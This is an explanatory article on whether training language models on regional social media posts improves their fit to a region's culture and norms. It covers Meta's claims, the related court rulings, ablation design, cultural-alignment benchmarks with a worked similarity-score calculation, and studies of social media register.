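# Does regional social media data improve a language model's cultural and normative fit to that region?

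## What is claimed for regional social media data?

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting the next word in a very large collection of writing. The contents of that collection shape what the model can do, so developers who want a model to suit a particular country often look for text from that country. One possible source is regional social media data, meaning the posts, comments and forum threads that people in one country or region write. The claim is that a model trained on this data will understand those people better.

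Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has said several times that training on a region's public posts helps its models understand that region's language and culture. In June 2024, when the company planned to start training on public posts from the European Union, Fratta (2024) warned in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* that without them Meta's models "won't accurately understand important regional languages, cultures or trending topics". Four days later, after the Irish data protection regulator had asked for a delay, Meta added that without local information it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", and it held back its assistant, Meta AI. Meta made a more definite promise to British users in *Building AI Technology for the UK in a Responsible and Transparent Way* (2024), saying that training on their public posts meant its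 models "will reflect British culture, history, and idiom". Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) has the longest list of benefits, which covers dialects, colloquialisms, "hyper-local knowledge" and the ways different countries use humour and sarcasm.

None of these three announcements cites an evaluation, such as a benchmark score or a comparison of a model before and after training on the posts. Meta may have such results internally. Builders of national models apply much the same reasoning to text from their own countries.

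### Why the claim matters in law

Posts are personal data, and under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) a company needs a legal basis for processing them. Meta relies on "legitimate interests", which does not require users' consent but does involve a three-step test. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. To assess necessity, the European Data Protection Board, made up of Europe's national regulators, says in its opinion on AI models that a regulator should ask whether the processing will allow the company to pursue the interest and whether there is a less intrusive way to pursue it (EDPB, 2024).

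A German court had to answer both questions quickly. On 12 May 2025 the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, which Meta planned to begin on 27 May. Meta replied that it needed the user data in particular to fit its AI to regional customs. Meta bore the burden of proof, but in interim proceedings it only had to show that its account was more likely true than not. The judges dismissed the application on 23 May. They wrote that they had no doubt that training on the posts was a suitable way to offer an AI fitted to regional customs. They cite no test of a model in the passage where they reach that finding.

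On the second question, the consumer organisation had proposed using anonymised data, synthetic data (computer-generated text), or only people's conversations with Meta's assistant. The court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. Its press release, quoted in a newsletter by the law firm Loschelder (2025), likewise mentions no milder means that would work equally well. The judges also decided against scraping the open web. They reasoned that it would intrude further on people's rights, because Meta's safeguards, such as the objection form, would not cover scraped data, and that it would not work as well, because Meta wanted "regional" data.

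That second reason needs more support, because plenty of text on the open web is also regional, such as a Bavarian newspaper, a town council's minutes or a local football club's forum. Whether posts help a model in ways that such text cannot is an empirical question, which the court could not settle in eleven days under a summary standard of review. The ruling is therefore very weak evidence that Meta's claim is true, although it is good evidence of how a court treated the claim.

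A newer dispute concerns this other kind of local text. In October 2026 Meta proposed terms that would have let it scrape the websites of companies with business accounts, including news publishers. Tameez (2026) reports in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* that Meta dropped the word "train" from the draft on 16 October, moved the starting date from 30 October to 20 November a week later, and paused the terms indefinitely on 5 November. By then courts in Norway and Brazil had issued preliminary injunctions and the British competition authority had opened an investigation. The Norwegian case began when ten media organisations, including the public broadcaster NRK, went to the Oslo District Court. Tomter and Aasen (2026) report in *Norske mediebedrifter tar Meta til retten* that the organisations did not want Meta to train AI on their journalism without their approval. Meta denied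 that it wanted to scrape news sites and said the terms were about accurate information on products for sale.

The pause changes little for ordinary users. *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the terms covered only business accounts and that Meta can already train on anyone's public posts. The pause also does not fully protect businesses, because the advertising terms still in force let Meta crawl advertisers' sites for training and other purposes, according to *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026).

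### Four things a model might learn

"Understanding a culture" can mean several things, and a model can succeed at one and fail at another. Suppose that in some region guests may refuse a second helping, but refusing the first dish, cooked by the grandmother, is an insult. A visitor invited to dinner at the home of a colleague's parents doesn't like the sound of that dish and asks a model for advice. The model drafts a warm message to the colleague in flawless local slang, but it advises the visitor to politely refuse the first dish.

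The model got the style right, meaning the way people write, with their slang, spelling, tone and jokes. It may also have the cultural knowledge, meaning facts about a region's customs, food, names, institutions and everyday life. For example, it might be able to name the dish, its ingredients and the holiday on which families eat it. But it got a norm wrong. A norm is a shared expectation about what behaviour is acceptable in a given situation. The norm may reflect a value, which is a general priority, such as tradition or self-direction, that guides judgements across many situations. A household that puts respect for elders above a guest's own preferences will apply that priority to marriage and money as well as to dinner.

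Knowledge, norms and values do not always match. Two regions can value hospitality equally and have opposite rules about the first dish. A young person can know the rule, follow it, and think it silly. Knowledge and norms are the hardest to separate, because "guests here do not refuse the first dish" is also a fact, which a model can recite when asked directly. A harder test is whether the model applies the rule when nobody has mentioned it, as with the visitor's question. *Cultural alignment*, a common term in this field, means how closely a model's answers match the knowledge, norms or values of a named population, so the term is vague unless the writer specifies which of the three is meant.

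Sorted this way, the claims in Meta's announcements are narrower than they sound. Dialects, colloquialisms and idiom are style, while history and "hyper-local knowledge" are cultural knowledge. Humour and sarcasm are mostly style, although knowing when a joke would offend requires understanding norms. The "regional customs" in the Cologne case could be either knowledge or norms. Meta also writes on its page about training data that it selects datasets to help make its models' output accurate, relevant and safe for users. This touches on acceptable behaviour but doesn't mention any region's idea of it. Meta makes no explicit claim about values in the announcements, though a reader could easily take "reflect their cultures" to include them. Many of the academic studies in this area measure values, so the companies' wording and the researchers' tests often concern different things.

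### How training text changes a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model reads a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and receives a penalty based on the probability *p* it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is usually −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce that penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. This process includes no explicit instruction about norms, so if the model learns the rule about the first dish, it does so because the rule helps to predict what people write.

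Continued pretraining applies the same procedure to a chosen corpus, starting from an already pretrained model. It costs far less than training from scratch, so it is the natural way for a university group or a national project to add local text.

After pretraining, developers use example conversations, ratings of the model's answers and tasks with checkable results to teach the model to follow instructions, reason and behave safely. This stage, called post-training, strongly influences how a model gives advice. A model might learn the dinner rule in pretraining and then learn, from thousands of approved answers, to always advise people to state their preferences politely.

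The training stage therefore matters when someone says that a company "trains on posts". Fratta wrote that Meta would use public content to build its foundational model, which suggests pretraining, where European posts would be one of a great many data sources. In an experiment that adds posts through continued pretraining, they make up a much larger share of the model's most recent training data. Neither the size of a gain nor a failure in such an experiment would necessarily carry over to Meta's products.

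### The case for posts, and the rival explanation

There is a decent argument that social media posts contain information other sources lack. An encyclopaedia will describe a regional dish but is less likely to record how a family teases a son-in-law who leaves it on his plate. People seldom write down norms that everyone around them shares, but when somebody breaks one, they complain, apologise, ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, and take sides in the comments. These threads record both the behaviour and the community's reaction to it. Some dialects also rarely appear in writing outside private messages and social media. The posts may be new to the model too, because an ordinary web collection probably contains few of them. The Cologne judges noted that search engines can find public content on Facebook and Instagram but that outsiders cannot readily scrape it.

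The rival hypothesis is that a model learns mainly slang and tone from posts, and it follows fairly directly from the way pretraining works. Local spelling, abbreviations and turns of phrase occur in nearly every post, so a model that learns them lowers its penalty often. The dinner rule might matter for prediction once in many thousands of posts, and even there most of the words are about something else. Social media also has its own register, a variety of language tied to a situation of use, and a model could become fluent in it without learning how the same people behave at the table. On this view, the model would learn local idiom, as Meta promises, but would still get the dinner rule wrong.

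Both accounts predict that the model will sound more local after training on posts, so its fluency can't show which account is right. They make different predictions about how the model will answer questions about norms written in plain language, without slang.

### Why a better score is not enough

Suppose a team adds a billion tokens of local posts to a model's training and its score on such questions rises from 60 to 68 per cent (invented figures). The gain may not be specific to social media, because extra training, text in the local language, or text about local matters could each have raised the score by itself.

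The team can separate them with an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one factor and holds the rest fixed. Here, the team trains several copies of the same starting model for the same number of steps and on the same number of tokens, and changes only the source of the training text.

| What another copy reads instead of local posts | What its gap from the posts copy shows |
|---|---|
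| Nothing further | The effect of posts and extra training together |
| General text from other regions, in the same language | The effect of local posts over any additional text |
| Local news, books and public documents | The effect of posts over other local text |
| Posts from another region, in the same language | The effect of the region, with the kind of writing held steady |

The third row is the most important test of the claim. If the copy trained on local newspapers also reaches 68, the team has shown that local text helps, but not that posts help more than other local text. If it reaches 64, half of the eight-point gain is specific to posts, provided that the gap between the two copies is larger than the variation between training runs that differ only in the random order of the text. The two copies have to be trained on the same number of tokens, not documents, because a thousand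 posts contain far fewer words than a thousand news articles.

This is close to the legal test. The EDPB first asks whether the processing serves the purpose, which corresponds roughly to the first row of the table. It then asks whether a less intrusive way exists. Answering that requires something like the third row, at least where the other local text contains less personal data and the company may lawfully use it. The Norwegian publishers' objections show that lawful use can't be assumed.

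Meta could have made the first comparison, between versions of its assistant trained with and without EU users' public posts, because it launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025, before it began training on those posts. Even if Meta had published the result, it would have been hard to interpret. Its April 2025 plan was to train on people's conversations with the assistant as well as their posts, so either could have caused a gain in the next version.

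## How is a model's fit to a region's culture measured?

The test used in an ablation determines whether a team can detect a change in style, knowledge, norms or values. Researchers mostly use one of two tests. They ask a model questions from an international survey and compare its answers with those of real respondents, or they quiz it on a country's customs and manners and mark its answers against ones that local people have checked. None of the studies below isolates the effect of regional posts, so none directly tests Meta's claim, but they show how much a score would mean in an experiment that did.

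### Surveys of values and opinions

The World Values Survey (WVS) has recorded people's values and beliefs around the world since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its items to build a cultural map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (a priority on security) to self-expression. The items cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride, plus two short indices of autonomy and materialism.

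Researchers draw the map by averaging each country's answers, putting the averages on a common scale and finding the two combinations of items along which countries differ most. They then place a model on the map by giving it the same items and applying the same formula. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried this with twelve models and a map of 88 countries. Two models refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten landed in the self-expression half, as expected from earlier studies of Western bias.

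The models' exact positions on the map are harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini were about three units apart, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were almost five units apart. Models from one developer presumably share much of their training text, so the origin of that text can't be the only thing that affects a model's position.

GlobalOpinionQA records how opinions vary within a country, whereas the map reduces each country to an average. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) took 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, and recorded what share of each country's respondents chose each option. It then compared these shares with the probabilities that a model gives to the same options. When asked whether a good democracy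 or a strong economy mattered more, the paper's model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent. In the survey, 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose it.

The questions cover more than norms. A view on whether sex between unmarried adults is acceptable is close to a norm, but a view on whether men make better business executives is an attitude that may reflect a value, and a view on whether Iran's government endangers the Middle East is an opinion about foreign affairs. An average over all the questions shows whose opinions a model resembles, but a team that wants to know about norms has to separate out the relevant questions first.

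### The similarity score, worked through

Let *P* be the distribution of answers in one population, *Q* the distribution in another (or in a model), and *M* the halfway point between them, option by option. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far a distribution departs from *M*:

KL(*P*‖*M*) = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ* / *mᵢ*)

The similarity score is then

Sim(*P*, *Q*) = 1 − √[½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)]

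The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no answers. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) explains that this distance is symmetric and bounded, while KL divergence is neither.

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) uses the score to test whether models' answers are closer to Indian or American opinion. It keeps 94 questions on which the two countries' answers have a similarity of at most 0.6. One is whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. The last column shows the answers of Sarvam-M, a model built for India.

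| Answer | India | US | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 98% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | <1% |
| Very good | 30% | 4% | <1% |
| Refused | 19% | <1% | <1% |

Because the figures are rounded, this calculation treats each "<1%" as half a per cent and rescales the columns to 100. For India and the US, the halfway distribution puts about 40 per cent on "very bad". The KL divergence from the halfway distribution is 0.249 for India and 0.316 for the US. The mean of the two is 0.282 and its square root is 0.531. Subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 0.469. Treating "<1%" as zero or one per cent instead keeps the similarity between 0.45 and 0.48. The same steps give Sarvam-M a similarity of 0.241 to India and 0.597 to the US.

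Agarwal and colleagues call the gap between those two numbers the Cultural Alignment Differential:

CAD = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)

Here it is 0.241 − 0.597 = −0.356, where a negative sign means a lean towards the US. But a model has more room to lean on some questions than on others, because the two countries disagree by different amounts. The normalised form divides by that room:

nCAD = CAD / [1 − Sim(India, US)]

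This gives −0.356 / 0.531, or about −0.67. The value must lie between −1 and +1 because, by the triangle inequality for Jensen–Shannon distance, a model's distances to the two countries can't differ by more than the distance between the countries. A model reaches −1 only if it reproduces the American distribution exactly.

This number measures only which of the two countries a model is nearer to, so a model equally far from both scores zero, however strange its answers. Sarvam-M isn't especially close to the Americans either, 37 per cent of whom did not call military rule very bad.

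A model could also score well on the military rule question by giving all five options equal probability. Its similarity would be 0.86 to India and 0.53 to the US, for an nCAD of about +0.62, because Indian answers to this question are spread widely across the options. If continued pretraining on Indian posts merely made a model less sure of its answers, its score on this question would therefore rise whatever the posts said. Post-training can have the opposite effect, since Durmus and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback tend to spread their probability less evenly than pretrained ones. How much this matters over all 94 questions depends on how widely Indians disagree on the rest of them. A team could check this with little effort by reporting the score for equal probabilities next to the model's.

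The formula also ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a country answers "very bad". A model that always answers "somewhat bad" and a model that always answers "very good" both get a similarity of zero. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move. On a four-point scale, the first model would score 0.67 and the second would still score 0. The Jensen–Shannon distance has a practical advantage for GlobalOpinionQA because, as *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) points out, the dataset doesn't include scores for the order of the options.

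### Quizzes on knowledge and etiquette

CulturalBench tests cultural knowledge with 1,227 multiple-choice questions on 45 regions. People wrote the questions, and five annotators who know the local culture checked each one. A typical question asks which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey (Hanuman). BLEnD (Myung et al., 2024) covers everyday knowledge in a range of cultures and languages. The Cultural Bias Score instead tests whether a model is more likely to fill a gap in a sentence with Western names and foods than with local ones.

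NormAd comes closer to norms. It describes a small scene and asks whether the behaviour in it was acceptable, with "yes", "no" and "neither" as the possible answers. In one scene Sarah eats dinner at a friend's home with her left hand. The test gives the model one of three amounts of help:

- the country alone ("in India")
- the country and a relevant value, such as respect for hygiene in dining
- the rule itself, that people there avoid eating with the left hand

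When the model is told only the country, it has to recall the rule and apply it. When it is given the rule, it needs no knowledge of India, so that version serves as a control. If local posts raised the model's score only in the country-only version, the model probably learned something about Indian manners. If they raised both scores equally, it may just have become better at reading short scenes.

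Both quizzes have few items for any one country. Agarwal and colleagues had 46 Indian questions from CulturalBench and 29 Indian scenes from NormAd. If we treat these items as random samples of Indian culture, a score of 80 per cent on the 46 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and a score of 50 per cent on the 29 scenes has a margin of about 18. The hypothetical gain from 60 to 68 per cent would be hard to distinguish from chance on either quiz.

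Repeating questions does not make up for having so few of them. Agarwal and colleagues asked each CulturalBench question 120 times, with five runs of each of the 24 possible option orders. This is a good way to remove the effect of option order, but it adds no new facts about India. One global model scored 81 per cent and the Indian model built on it scored 79, a drop they mark as statistically significant. Each question is worth 2.2 points, so the drop can only be significant if the test counts the repeats as separate observations. Comparing two copies of a model on the same questions helps somewhat, because a hard question is usually hard for both.

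### How stable are the answers?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five leading models of the time and varied only the presentation, either reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. Answers varied across the fifteen countries in their data with a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change in format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so a model could appear to move from one country's opinions to another's just because the format changed.

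The answer options given to a model also affect the result. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison.

Later work has mostly extended this criticism. Nguyen and Ahmad object that Khan and colleagues treat all instability as one thing, and they measure its sources separately. For each model and question, they add the spread across repeated runs to the spread across 30 wordings of the prompt, then divide the sum by the spread between models. A ratio above 1 means that noise is larger than the differences between models that a researcher hopes to detect. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question. Changing only the tone of the instruction, for example to friendly or combative,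 moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, which is comparable to the distance between actual countries.

That ratio also rises when models agree with each other, even if the question separates countries well, because its denominator is the spread between models. It also describes only a single run of the survey. A team can average over many wordings, and in an ablation it can give every copy the same prompts, so that a shift affecting all copies equally cancels out. Someone who concludes from a single published position on the map that a model is, say, culturally Dutch can do neither.

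*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) notes that people's answers also change with the framing and order of questions, but argues that a model's answer should not change drastically when the meaning stays the same. Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. The best evidence for this comes from *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), where rewording the prompt changed a model's scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3 per cent on average (relative to their mean) but its decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5 per cent. The problem may therefore lie more with questionnaires than with measuring values in general.

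The method of collecting answers can matter as much as the wording. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four models with World Values Survey respondents and let each model reason before answering. When he sampled many answers from one Mistral model, their mean squared difference from American averages was 0.022, about as small as the gap between two Western countries. When he took only the model's most probable output, the difference was 0.188, more than twice the gap between Germany and Iran (0.069).

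Libovický also found that a model can match people's average answers most closely and still fail to reproduce how those answers are related. For example, people who want a larger role for religion are also more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. He measured how strongly each pair of answers was related, among people and across runs of a model, and calculated the distance between the two patterns. This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations, but was 1.62 for the Mistral model with the excellent averages.

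A model can also score well by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) asked models to represent many countries and found that the models placed nearly all the countries close together, near the middle of each scale. A model that gives the same middling answer for every country will appear to represent a country with middling views well. A test of whether local posts improve fit therefore has to check that the model's answers moved towards those of the target country and away from those of the others.

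### Whose values, and in what situation?

All these instruments compare a model with a nation. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, uses the survey's demographic weights to build its national distributions, so that groups count in proportion to their share of the public. It then compares these distributions with the model's using two distance measures. But weighting still produces one distribution per country, and a model can match it without representing any particular group well.

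The most thorough attempt to study differences within countries is Re3Culture, a dataset presented in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). The team built it with more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, though a table in the paper lists 924. They screened participants for a sustained connection to the culture, using criteria such as residence, language, family background and self-identification, then recruited across age, gender and either region or ethnicity. All participants had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, and the team does not claim that they represent the national populations.

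Each participant filled in two standard values questionnaires. One was the PVQ-21, which scores people on ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including tradition, conformity and self-direction. Participants also wrote principles for how people in their culture should behave in particular areas of life. They then answered questions about concrete situations. The researchers collected candidate questions from real chatbot conversations and existing datasets, and used a language model to filter out those that involved no real choice between values. Participants could only answer a question after rating it at least 4 out of 5 for importance, for cultural distinctiveness and for plausibility in real life. For each question they answered, they picked and ranked the values that mattered, wrote a response, and listed behaviour to avoid. They did this twice, once for what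 they believed their community expects and once for what they personally thought right. This produced about 6,400 annotated situations.

Yao and colleagues then tested how well the questionnaire predicts the choices. For example, if someone's PVQ-21 scores put tradition above self-direction, they checked whether that person also ranked tradition higher when a real situation involved both values. The scores predicted the order correctly about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Scores from people with very different profiles were less accurate, so the questionnaire has some predictive value, but not much.

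I would not take 0.53 as the true strength of the link, and neither should anyone planning an experiment.

The PVQ-21 has only about two items per value, and a language model sorted the participants' ranked values into Schwartz's ten categories. Errors in either the questionnaire scores or the sorting would move the figure towards 50. The paper also gives no ceiling, such as how often a person's ranking in one situation predicts the same person's ranking in a similar one.

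The differences between topics are more convincing, and they mean that no single ranking of values can describe participants' answers on every topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in situations about law, rights and social justice (shares of 0.201 and 0.153), but far less weight than self-direction in situations about personal life choices (0.115 and 0.361).

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) describes a similar finding for models by Shen and colleagues. They compared three common ways of extracting a model's values and found that the results correlated only weakly with the model's behaviour in situations that involve those values. A model could give "respect for elders" the highest rating on a questionnaire and still tell the dinner guest to refuse the grandmother's dish.

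Re3Culture also measures variation within countries. On the Schwartz scores, the average difference was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. A model that moves closer to "Japan" may therefore have moved closer to some Japanese people and away from others. This is a particular concern with social media data, because frequent posters are not a random sample of a country's population.

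Two further results suggest that developers cannot reliably infer users' values from the answers they prefer or the conclusions they reach. Yao and colleagues examined feedback from an existing set of conversations on values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4 per cent of it gave agreement with the user's values as a reason for preferring an answer, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness. In the other result, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, but the Singaporean cared about accuracy and the Chinese participant about public safety and social order.

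### Telling the four apart

| Instrument | What a higher score can show | Main risk of misreading it |
|---|---|---|
| WVS cultural map | Closer average values | Wording and tone move the position |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Closer opinions, with norms and values mixed in | Flatter answers can pass for local ones |
| CulturalBench, BLEnD | More cultural knowledge | A model may recite a custom and not apply it |
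| NormAd, country only | Better recall and use of norms | Few scenes per country |
| Re3Culture | Closer priorities in concrete situations | Four Asian cultures, no national sample |

Knowledge is the easiest of the four to isolate, because the questions have answers that local people can check. Values are the hardest, and testing a claim about them requires several wordings of the questions, more than one distance measure and some concrete situations. Re3Culture's two sets of answers can help separate norms from values, since one covers what a community expects, which is close to a norm, and the other covers what a person endorses, which is close to a value. Yao and colleagues found that models playing members of a culture usually matched the community's expectations more closely than its members' personal views. A model may therefore learn a community's view of itself more readily than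 its members' own priorities.

None of the instruments in the table measures style. Agarwal and colleagues came closest in a separate experiment, in which 115 Indian participants wrote short essays, some with a model's suggestions and some without. They converted the essays into numerical representations of their content and wording, then calculated how similar the assisted essays were to the unassisted ones. This similarity depends on content as well as style, so an essay about pizza will differ from one about dosa even if its phrasing is just as Indian. To isolate style, a team could keep the content the same and ask local readers which of two versions sounds like someone from their region.

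None of these tests measures how well a model handles the visitor's dinner question. NormAd prompts the model to judge whether someone behaved acceptably, which reveals that manners are at issue. A closer test would have the model write the visitor's message from a prompt with no hint about etiquette, and have people from the region judge the response.

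## How does social media writing differ, and what do models learn from it?

The rival hypothesis is that a model learns mainly slang and tone from posts. Much of that tone is not regional, because people complain about late buses in much the same way in Auckland and in Leeds. A model can therefore pick up two separate sets of habits, those of people who write online and those of people from one place. Corpus linguists, who study language by counting features in large collections of text, have a good method for describing the online habits.

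### Comparing registers by counting

The linguist Douglas Biber developed multi-dimensional analysis in the 1980s to compare varieties of speech and writing. It has four steps:

1. A program labels the words in each text and counts grammatical features, such as contractions, questions, nouns and uses of "I" and "you".
2. The researcher converts the counts to rates per 1,000 words and rescales them, so that 0 is the average for the collection and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
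3. Factor analysis, a statistical procedure, finds sets of features whose rates rise and fall together across texts. Each set forms a dimension.
4. A text's score on a dimension is the sum of its values for the features at one end, minus the sum for the features at the other end.

The researcher then reads texts from both ends of the dimension to work out what it means. Biber's best-known dimension runs from "involved" language, with contractions, "I", "you" and verbs like "think", to "informational" language, with many nouns, prepositions and long words. In a simplified version with three features and invented figures, a forum thread that is 1.5 above average for contractions, 1.2 above for "I" and "you", and 1.0 below for nouns scores 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 3.7. A town council's minutes, at −0.8, −1.1 and +1.3 on the same features, score −3.2.

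*Chatbots language design* (2021) used Biber's tagging program to compare collections of conversations, but had to go back to the individual features because a score doesn't show which features produced it.

Short posts cause a worse problem, because in a post of 20 words one contraction is a rate of 50 per 1,000 words and no contraction is a rate of 0, with nothing in between. The linguists Isobelle Clarke and Jack Grieve got round this by recording only whether each feature was present or absent. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019) describes how they did this with 16,914 tweets that earlier researchers had labelled as racist, sexist or neither. The first of their four dimensions tracked the length of the tweet, so they dropped it and interpreted the other three. Clarke used a short-text version of the method in *Linguistic variation across Twitter and Twitter trolling*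 (2020) to compare general tweets with tweets that other users had called trolling. In *A Multi-Dimensional Analysis of English Tweets* (2022), she looked for the most common patterns in English tweets.

The discarded dimension shows that an apparent difference between posts and newspaper articles may only be a difference in length. The same problem comes up when researchers train models on posts.

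### What sets posts apart

*Characterising Online News Comments* applied Biber's method to a large set of comments on news sites and compared them with other online registers. The comments were mainly informal arguments, involved and full of evaluation but also informational. The study concludes that online registers are a mode of communication distinct from both speech and writing.

A model might learn norms from these arguments, but Biber's method measures only the grammar people use to express a stance, not what the stance is about. A comment calling the grandmother's cooking disgusting could get the same score as one calling the guest's refusal disgusting. A model could similarly learn to sound opinionated without learning which opinion is common locally.

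Posts are also short. Liimatta, who applied Biber's method to Reddit in *Exploring register variation on Reddit* (2019), notes in later work on text length that the median social media comment may have only a few dozen words. Posts on X (formerly Twitter) are shorter still. About half of the million posts sampled for *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) had 30 tokens or fewer, and only 1.3 per cent had more than 100.

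A 30-token post can't explain much, so readers have to supply the context. On X, that context might be yesterday's football match or a joke that was going around last week. Xing and colleagues point out that Reddit's topic-based communities and threaded replies leave more room for explanation and disagreement. Splitting threads into single posts before training separates a breach of a norm from the community's reaction, which is usually in the replies.

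Even one platform contains several kinds of writing. *A multivariate register perspective on Reddit* (Frenken) measures 42 features of grammar and vocabulary in texts from 33 Reddit communities and finds that the communities form overlapping clusters. *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) also examines meaning, using two months of English comments from 474 communities. It uses BERT, an earlier language model that represents each occurrence of a word according to its context, to group the occurrences by sense. It then looks for words and senses specific to one community and checks the results against glossaries written by users.

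The communities with the most distinctive language were medium-sized, with loyal and very active members who talked to each other a lot. A country's posts will contain the vocabularies of many such groups, such as knitters, day traders and fans of one video game. A model that learns these vocabularies learns something an outsider would miss, but not necessarily something about the country.

### Words that mark a place

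Dialect words are more promising as a sign of region. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealand English on Reddit, collected differences that users had mentioned in their comments. The resulting list has 51 lexical variables (different words for the same thing, such as "lift" and "elevator"), 13 semantic variables (where a word's meaning changes) and only three grammatical variables. Users seem to notice vocabulary far more than grammar, so a list like this probably misses some distinctive features of local writing.

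A model can learn to write "lift" instead of "elevator" for New Zealand readers without learning anything else about the country. Other words require some cultural knowledge. In New Zealand, for example, "the dairy" where someone buys milk is a corner shop. A model could work this out from enough posts about buying pies and newspapers at the dairy and still not know the local norms, such as whether a customer may walk in barefoot.

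Text that mixes languages is harder to understand. A student in Delhi might write "kal ka scene kya hai?" to ask "what's the plan for tomorrow?" The grammar is Hindi, written in Latin letters. "Scene" is an English word, but here it means a plan. "Kal" can mean either "yesterday" or "tomorrow", and only the verb "hai" ("is") shows that it means "tomorrow" here. A model trained on edited Hindi and English might have seen all of these words and still struggle with the sentence.

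### What forum text does to a model's general ability

The most thorough experiment on register and pretraining is *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025). It varies the register (the kind of writing) and not the region, so it bears on the claim about regional posts without testing it directly. The team started from a large collection of English web pages that a classifier had already labelled by register. For each register, they sampled up to 100 billion tokens and trained a new model with 1.71 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). All the models had the same design and trained on about 100 billion tokens, with some text repeated for the three smallest sets.

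They tested the models on nine standard benchmarks, which cover school science, general knowledge, sentence completion, and common sense about objects and social situations. The table gives the average accuracy at the end of training.

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5% |
| Unfiltered web text | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things or people | 45.2% |
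| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1% |
| Informational description (wikis and similar) | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion (forums) | 43.1% |
| Spoken (interviews, speeches) | 42.2% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Advertising and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated text | 37.4% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

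Forum text ranks in the middle, 1.3 points above news articles. This should surprise anyone who assumes edited journalism is better training text, although these benchmarks test very little of what journalism is for.

Myntti and colleagues then mixed the stronger registers in equal shares. A mix of instructions, descriptions and the instruct-and-inform pages reached 46.6 per cent accuracy. Adding opinion raised this to 47.5, and then adding narrative lowered it slightly to 47.2. Adding interactive discussion lowered it further to 46.4, and adding spoken text as well barely changed it (46.5). All of these mixes still beat the unfiltered web text.

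The drop of 0.9 points is weak evidence that forum text harms a model. Adding forums to the mix cut every other register's share from a fifth to a sixth, so the team can't tell whether the forum text did harm or just replaced something better. They also trained only one model per mix, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The drop also depends on how the scores are averaged. One of the nine benchmarks, MMLU, consists of 57 school and professional subjects, and the main average counts it once. The paper also gives an average that counts each subject as a separate test, and adding forums raised that score from 32.0 to 32.5 per cent. Together, the two averages imply that forum text improved MMLU by about 0.7 points and lowered the other eight benchmarks by about 1.1 on average. Forum text therefore seems to have helped with some things and hurt others, without a large effect in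 either direction.

None of the nine benchmarks tests knowledge of a particular culture. The closest is SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, on which the narrative and opinion models did well. But SIQA scores changed by about three points at most during training, so the benchmark couldn't have shown much. The experiment also used only English text, and forum writing differs from X posts. The team excluded documents of 200 characters or fewer, and most of the X posts described above would be too short to include on their own.

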